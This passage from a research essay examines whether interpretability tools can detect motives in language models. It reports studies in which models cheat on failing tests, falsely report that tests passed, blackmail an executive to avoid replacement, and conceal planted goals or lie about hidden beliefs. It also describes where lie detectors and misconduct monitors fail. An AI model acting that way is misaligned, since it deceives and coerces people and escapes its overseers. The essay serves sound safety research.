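Subtracting 0.25 of this vector reduced cheating more than subtracting the same amount of a "desperation" vector, which supports Peiris. But when the team split their vector into parts, subtracting the part related to mood reduced cheating most of all. The situation and the emotion may not be separate in the model, and this experiment doesn't show which matters more.

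At the strength in the last row of the table, the model stopped cheating at least partly because it no longer registered that the tests had failed. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that they had passed, even straight after receiving a message that they had failed. At 0.25, it still recognised that the tests contradicted each other and kept trying honest fixes for longer. Counting only the cheating would miss this difference.

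### From influence to motive

The evidence supports the two weaker claims about Claude Sonnet 4.5, that its activations contain information about emotions or situations closely tied to them, and that changing this information changes what the model does. The strongest claim would be that the model blackmails the executive *in order to* achieve something, such as avoiding replacement.

The vectors alone cannot establish this, partly because they represent the emotion most relevant at each point in the text, whichever character has it. In the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" vector's activation first rose as the model read an email in which the executive begged a colleague to keep quiet. It rose again when the model was writing as Alex. High activation can therefore reflect the executive's desperation or Alex's.

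The position at which the emotion vectors are read helps to distinguish the emotional tone of a user's message from that of the coming reply. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages that called for a reply with a different emotional tone. They compared readings at the end of the user's message with readings at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The two sets of readings were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.11), and those at the colon better predicted the reply's emotional tone (0.87 against 0.59).

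Even at the colon, the vectors reflect the upcoming words. The team found no sign that the assistant's emotional state persists in the activations from one token to the next, though the model can attend to earlier tokens and so could track such a state in another way. But a motive has to last long enough to make an agent look for another route when something blocks the first, and a vector that follows the current phrase doesn't show that anything in the model lasts that long.

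Goldenberg and Gross, who study human emotion, make a related criticism, arguing that fear or anger changes a person's attention, speed and motivation all at once, whereas Claude's vectors only affect what it writes, as any other feature of the context would. They conclude that the study found concepts of emotions, not states that work like emotions. They are right that nobody has shown a shift in motivation. Their claim that the model's attention does not narrow is weaker, because they cite no measurement of it. Steering could well change what a language model takes from earlier tokens, since that depends on its activations.

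They also object that a consistent vector for each emotion doesn't fit the evidence that the brain activity in a human emotion varies from one occasion to the next. But the method produces one vector per word by averaging activations over more than a thousand stories. It would do so even if the activations varied widely from story to story, so a single vector is not evidence of consistency.

Strong "anger" steering can change the model's behavior while leaving its motive unclear. Under this steering, Alex told the whole company about the affair. That did nothing to prevent the replacement, because Alex's threat was useful only while the affair was secret. Steering may have given the model a different aim, such as revenge, or it may have made the model write what angry characters do in stories, with no further aim.

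Researchers could test whether the model blackmails to avoid replacement by changing what blackmail would achieve. In one version, another executive offers to cancel the replacement if Alex asks her to. In another, the replacement is final and no threat can reverse it. If the motive is to avoid replacement, the model should ask the other executive in the first version and have no reason to blackmail anyone in the second. If steering with "desperate" increased blackmail just as much in both, desperation would be influencing blackmail in some way other than through the aim of avoiding replacement.

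### The "loving" vector

In an early check, Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model twelve messages that each suggested an emotion without naming it. Topics included a daughter's first steps, a colleague who had taken credit for the user's work, and someone trying to break into the user's flat. The "loving" vector was active just before the model replied to each one. They consider this consistent with a tendency to reply with empathy. The activation could also reflect the emotional topics or, on the most generous interpretation, care for the user.

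The eight messages from the later experiment make the topic a less likely explanation. The "loving" vector rose between the end of the message and the colon in all eight, although the topic stayed the same. One message was about a boring sales report and another about edible honey found in Egyptian tombs. The model was probably preparing a friendly reply, which is also the team's interpretation.

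But if the vector also rises before a reply about old honey, its rise is weak evidence that the model is responding to someone's need. A signal that appears before almost every reply has a Bayes factor close to 1 as evidence of care. Some vectors may also give high readings whatever the text. When Hollowell tried the twelve messages on the Google model, the intended emotion never had the highest reading. After Hollowell subtracted each vector's average, the intended emotion was among the top 15 of the 171 every time. Hollowell chose this correction after the first test failed, and so treated the result only as a clue. Still, it suggests comparing the "loving" readings with those for plain requests, such as converting miles to kilometres.

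To separate the three explanations, the researchers could take another of the team's messages, from a user who has had sharp chest pains for weeks and is sure they are nothing serious. They could then ask for a warm reply to it, a reply of at most ten blunt words, or a translation of it into French. The vector should be high in all three cases if it reflects the topic, but only in the first if it reflects preparation of a warm reply.

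Testing for care requires a task in which the model isn't replying to anyone, so that a warm tone can't be mistaken for care. Suppose the model is processing pharmacy orders and could notice that a stranger's prescription is ten times too strong. Correcting it takes several extra steps, and the stranger will never know. If weakening the "loving" vector affects only the model's tone, the model should correct such prescriptions as often as before. If the model corrects fewer dangerous doses but just as many misspelt addresses, the vector influences something closer to concern for people's welfare.

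To call this a motive, the researchers would also have to block the correction and see whether the model finds another way to protect the patient, such as alerting the pharmacist. The model should stop trying once someone else has fixed the dose. Even then, it might be protecting the patient to get a good evaluation, so they would also need a version of the test in which leaving the error alone would get a better score.

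### How far the tools can be relied on

The study's claims are more cautious than the phrase "functional emotions" might suggest. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) quotes the study as interpreting its results as evidence that models represent emotion concepts that influence behaviour, not that models feel emotions as humans do. The study also warns that vectors built from stories may favour stereotyped or explicit expressions of emotion, and that details may differ between models.

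Steering has also worked outside Claude in some respects. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* reports that emotion vectors changed the behaviour of models with as few as 124 million weights. The link with cheating has been less consistent. In the open model GPT-OSS-20B, Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found that their vector was as high in runs that failed honestly as in runs that ended in cheating.

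Anthropic suggests monitoring vectors such as "desperate" for early warning of misconduct, but false alarms could be a serious problem. In Qwen, 73% of the runs without cheating reached, at some point, the level at which cheating typically occurred in other runs. If one in a hundred runs on similar tasks involved cheating, an alarm set at that level would go off in about 73 of the hundred, and at most one of those 73 would involve cheating. A rise within a run was more informative than any fixed level, but it also often failed to distinguish runs with cheating from runs without it.

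*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason was that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less. The company already uses monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team does not yet consider those tools reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

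## Testing motive detectors on models whose goals are known

Researchers can measure how often a motive detector is right only in cases where they already know the motive. Hein's group could control only what happened to people beforehand, whereas AI researchers can train a goal into a model. They still have to show that the model acquired the goal and not just the behaviour that goes with it.

### Why clear cases are hard to find

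In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe this problem for strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. Because the definition includes a purpose, a detector for strategic deception is a kind of motive detector. They conclude that researchers lack the examples needed to test one.

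A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice misleads her, but probably by reflex. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs to influence what an opponent thinks, and would have no reason to bluff if the opponent had seen the cards. Smith and colleagues suggest distinguishing reflex from deliberate deception by changing what the target believes. A dog that keeps whining to go out and play when its owner is plainly sceptical has probably just learned that whining opens the door.

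This test is harder to run on a language model, because a new situation may also change how the model interprets its task. One benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent and has the president ask whether some documents are safe after a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, but it also described its ramrod posture and steady voice, so it may have been writing fiction without intending to mislead anyone. In another test, Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to convince the model otherwise. Gemini may have come to believe that it was Qwen, in which case it was mistaken rather than deceptive.

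Language models have no known drives like an animal's, so researchers can't assume what a model wants and infer its beliefs from its actions. In a conversation, a model only produces words, so researchers have no other behavior to compare them with. Models that edit files or send emails do provide such behavior, but Smith and colleagues warn that it is often just as hard to label because more explanations are possible.

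### A model with a planted goal

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tried to create a clear case of a model with a known goal in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to seek high scores from reward models, which are networks that score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human raters.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe the training in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. In the first stage, the model read documents about an invented paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford, which listed 52 biases that all reward models were said to share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. In the second stage, the team trained the model to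 act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

The other five biases test whether the model had a goal, because a model aiming for high scores would act on them, while one that had learned 47 separate habits would have no reason to. Marks's team reported that the model acted on biases it had only read about. This is good evidence of something more general than habit, but the model might have learned to do whatever the invented paper listed, regardless of scores. To check, the team could have told it that the reward models no longer favoured chocolate. If its goal was high scores, it should have stopped adding chocolate to recipes.

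Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) notes that three of them found the goal. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and had no access to its activations or training data.

The successful teams used several kinds of evidence. They had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal things it has learned to hide when speaking as the assistant. They also used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features that researchers label by looking at the texts that activate them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that interpretability tools had helped in its earlier experiments by leading auditors back to the training data that had planted the goal. If a goal arose unplanned, there might be no such data to find.

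### Repeating the audit without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with AI agents instead of human teams and with a tool that puts activations into words. To build the tool, they trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in text and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. A description scored higher when the reconstruction was closer to the original activation.

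Agents with this tool found the hidden goal in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing any of the training data. Without the tool, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

An agent could also succeed without identifying a motive. It won if it established that the model knew about its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon. Someone can know that examiners favour neat handwriting but write neatly for another reason. The agents had evidence that the model knew about the biases and acted on them, but they did not have to show that scoring well was its reason for doing so.

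Another weakness of the tool is that the model that produced the descriptions started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained traces of the invented Oxford paper. When it described an activation from a chocolate recipe as a case of "known reward model biases", it might have been adding its own knowledge to what was in the activation. The descriptions also sometimes include plainly false details, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and checks them by other methods.

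*AuditBench* tests auditing tools on many more models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and gave an AI agent ten guesses at each version's behaviour. The agent found the behaviour 35.5% of the time using only ordinary chat, and 58% of the time with the best tool, which had a second model write varied openings for the audited model to continue. Tools that read or changed activations helped the agent with some models but slightly worsened its results on those trained most strongly not to confess. Steering models towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%, partly because the steered models confessed to faults they did not have.

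Most of the 14 labels in *AuditBench*, such as flattery or growing steadily more enthusiastic, describe what a model does rather than why. A tool could therefore do well on the benchmark without being able to identify a motive.

### Planted goals and unplanned ones

A detector that works on planted goals is useful only if unplanned goals leave similar traces. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the planting method matters by using seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. The team adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but how easily the tools could detect a quirk still varied greatly with the training method. Quirks were often harder to detect when the team mixed them into a model's normal training, which is closer to how an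 unplanned goal would arise.

Planting a behaviour can also damage a model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 of these models with the logit lens, a method that converts activations from the middle of a network into words. The better a model had kept its general knowledge, the more clearly the logit lens revealed its planted behaviour (a correlation of 0.76). Because narrow training can make a planted goal unusually easy to read, and damage from training can make it unusually hard, success on planted goals doesn't tell us how well a detector would do on a goal that nobody planted.

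The results for lie detectors are discouraging. In *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute trained 13 models to hold a hidden belief and deny it. One model believed the user was a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it chose the feminine "allée", but when asked directly about the user's gender, it said it had no information. The belief affected the translation even though nobody had asked about it. Smith and colleagues found this kind of conduct missing from most conversations.

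The team compared detectors on these models and on models that it had simply instructed to lie. The scores are the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.50:

| Detector | Lies on instruction | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on true and false statements | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe applied after asking "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
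| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Another AI model that read the liars' written reasoning did much better on the trained lies (0.82). But it had an advantage, because Cooney and colleagues had kept only examples in which that reasoning revealed the hidden belief. They point out that building such a test is circular, because confirming what a model really believes is already a form of lie detection. A model that hid its belief everywhere could therefore not be included in the test.

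von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found one reason why such probes fail. Many of the eight they tested strongly tracked something that had gone along with truth in the training data, such as whether the model was following its instructions.

### Representing a motive and having one

A detector may also detect somebody else's motive. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) gave Google's Gemma 4 12B a story about Dr Bauer, a physician who discovers that a colleague, Dr Schmitt, is billing an insurer for services he never provided. In some versions, Dr Bauer reports him. The model then rated how far various motives explained what Dr Bauer did.

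Wu and Shi trained a probe for each of four motives on short texts about 70 everyday events, which differed only in the sentence stating why the person acted. They applied the probes just as the model was about to give its rating, and put both measures on one scale, where 1 is the average for texts that state the motive and 0 the average for texts that state its opposite. These are the results when Dr Bauer reported the fraud inside the clinic:

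| Motive | Probe reading | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Intent to harm Dr Schmitt | 0.10 | −0.02 |

People who read the same story rate Dr Bauer higher on self-interest and malice than the model does. Wu and Shi used probes to test whether the model represents these motives without reporting them. They found no sign of this, since the probe readings for both motives were as low as the model's ratings. For duty and concern, the model's ratings were well above the probe readings, and Wu and Shi conclude that the model reports more virtue than it represents.

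The first conclusion is well supported for malice. Giving Dr Bauer a grudge raised the probe reading and the model's rating by similar amounts. The evidence is weaker for self-interest. Adding that the two doctors were rivals for a job raised the model's rating of self-interest by 0.50 but the probe reading by only 0.03. The rivalry must have affected something in the model that the probe largely missed. If the probes are better at detecting motives that a text states outright than motives a reader has to infer, the low reading for concern may also be a failure of the probe.

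When the story said outright that Dr Bauer wanted to harm Dr Schmitt, the malice probe's output rose to about 1. Gemma was representing Dr Bauer's motive, not trying to harm anyone itself, and a safety monitor built on this probe would raise the same alarm for a crime novel. Steering doesn't settle whether a direction represents a character's motive or the model's own. When Wu and Shi strengthened the direction for a malicious motive, the model rated Dr Bauer as more malicious, which shows that the model uses the direction to judge him.

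To test whether the same direction can contribute to a motive of the model's own, researchers would have to give the model a task. They could ask it to draw up the clinic's holiday rota, without mentioning anyone's motives, and strengthen the malice direction while it worked. If the model gave Dr Schmitt the worst dates, they could then prevent it from assigning him those dates and see whether it found another way to disadvantage him.

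### Models that report being motivated

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) studied models' motivation from their behaviour alone. They asked five models to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. The ratings were consistent when the team repeated the question (average correlation 0.88) and differed by type of task. The models rated explaining code high, for instance, and counting to a billion low.

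The ratings also predicted behaviour. When a model had to choose one of two tasks to carry out, it tended to pick the one it had rated higher in a separate session. Higher ratings went with better performance as judged by another AI model (correlations of 0.33 to 0.41) and, more weakly, with longer answers. Nahum and colleagues conclude that the models behave as if they have motivation.

Some of this could reflect ability. No chatbot can count to a billion well, so the task itself may explain both the low rating and the poor result. The team's next experiment is more informative because it kept the task the same and changed only a sentence before the task. Calling a task futile or meaningless reduced effort and performance, while encouraging sentences had mixed effects. However, the futility sentence included the words "no point in trying hard", which the model could have interpreted as permission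 to write less.

The study measured how strongly models preferred a task, not what goal led them to choose it. Models were more likely to choose a task when promised $1,000 for it, even though they could not spend the money. They may have been seeking a reward or may have learned from human writing that people choose the paid job.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model's internal states can distinguish between two hypotheses that predict the same behaviour in every test, if the hypotheses involve different computations. Researchers could look for a direction in those states that predicts the motivation ratings, then strengthen it while keeping the task and its wording the same. If ratings, choices and effort all rose, a single internal state would probably lie behind them. If only the ratings rose, the direction would affect the model's reports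 of its motivation and little else. Neither result would reveal the model's goal.

### A proposed experiment: the same help for different reasons

A network version of Hein's experiment would need models that help in the same way for different reasons. Suppose that researchers take many copies of one model and train them all to check spreadsheets and report errors to the user. They train some copies to want the user to have a correct spreadsheet, some to want a high score from a grader, and some to want to follow the company manual. A fourth group learns only from examples of reporting errors, with no reason attached. In ordinary work all four groups behave alike, but they should come apart when the situation changes:

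| Situation | User's benefit | High score | Manual | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Reports | Reports | Reports | Reports |
| The user has already fixed the error | Stays silent | Reports | Reports | Reports |
| The grader marks down error reports | Reports | Stays silent | Reports | Reports |
| The manual says to ignore this kind of error | Reports | Reports | Stays silent | Reports |

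The researchers would label each model by what it did in the last three situations, regardless of what they had meant to train into it. They should use several versions of each situation, because a single one can mislead. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent in a simple grid world had to fetch a key to open a door. In a version with no door, the key still influenced where the agent went. Fetching keys may just have become a habit, so this result doesn't show that the agent wanted the key for its own sake.

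The detector would learn only from activations recorded during ordinary work, when every model reads the same spreadsheet and gives the same report, so it could not rely on differences in wording, which let probes succeed even on random networks. Starting from copies of one model also matters. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes an experiment with up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two tasks. A classifier that read their weights could not tell which task a network had learned. The paper presents this as evidence that goals are not directly encoded in a network. A less sweeping explanation is that separately trained networks can do the same thing with quite different weights, and using copies of one model should reduce that problem.

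The detector might still learn to recognise how a goal was planted. To guard against this, the researchers could plant each goal with invented documents in some models and with rewards in others, then train the detector on one group and test it on the other. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* (2026) describes a similar design for detecting lies. Researchers trained probes on lies that models had been instructed to tell, then tested them on other lies, such as pretending not to know an answer when the user had stated a harmful intention.

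Another group of models should be trained on the same documents, except that the documents would describe a different company's model as wanting high scores. These models would represent the goal without having it. If the detector also flagged them, it would be detecting the representation of a motive, as Wu and Shi's probes did.

The sample size would be the number of models, not the number of spreadsheets they checked. If the detector were right about 32 of 40 new models, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from about 65% to 90%. It should also outperform simpler methods, such as asking each model why it reports errors or testing it in one of the changed situations.

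If the detector passed, the researchers could test whether the activity it found was part of the motive. They could copy that activity from a model whose goal is to benefit the user into one whose goal is a high score. If the activity is part of the motive, the second model should then report errors even when the grader marks it down for doing so, but not report errors the user has already fixed. If it instead reported more errors in every case, the activity would affect reporting but would not be part of the motive.

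The last set of test models should have goals that nobody planted. The researchers could reward some copies for useful error reports, give them no documents about goals, and use their behavior in the changed situations to work out what goal each had learned. Some might fit none of the four columns, for example by reporting errors only to users who thank them. A detector trained on the four planted groups would still assign such a model to one of them, so it would also need a "none of these" option.
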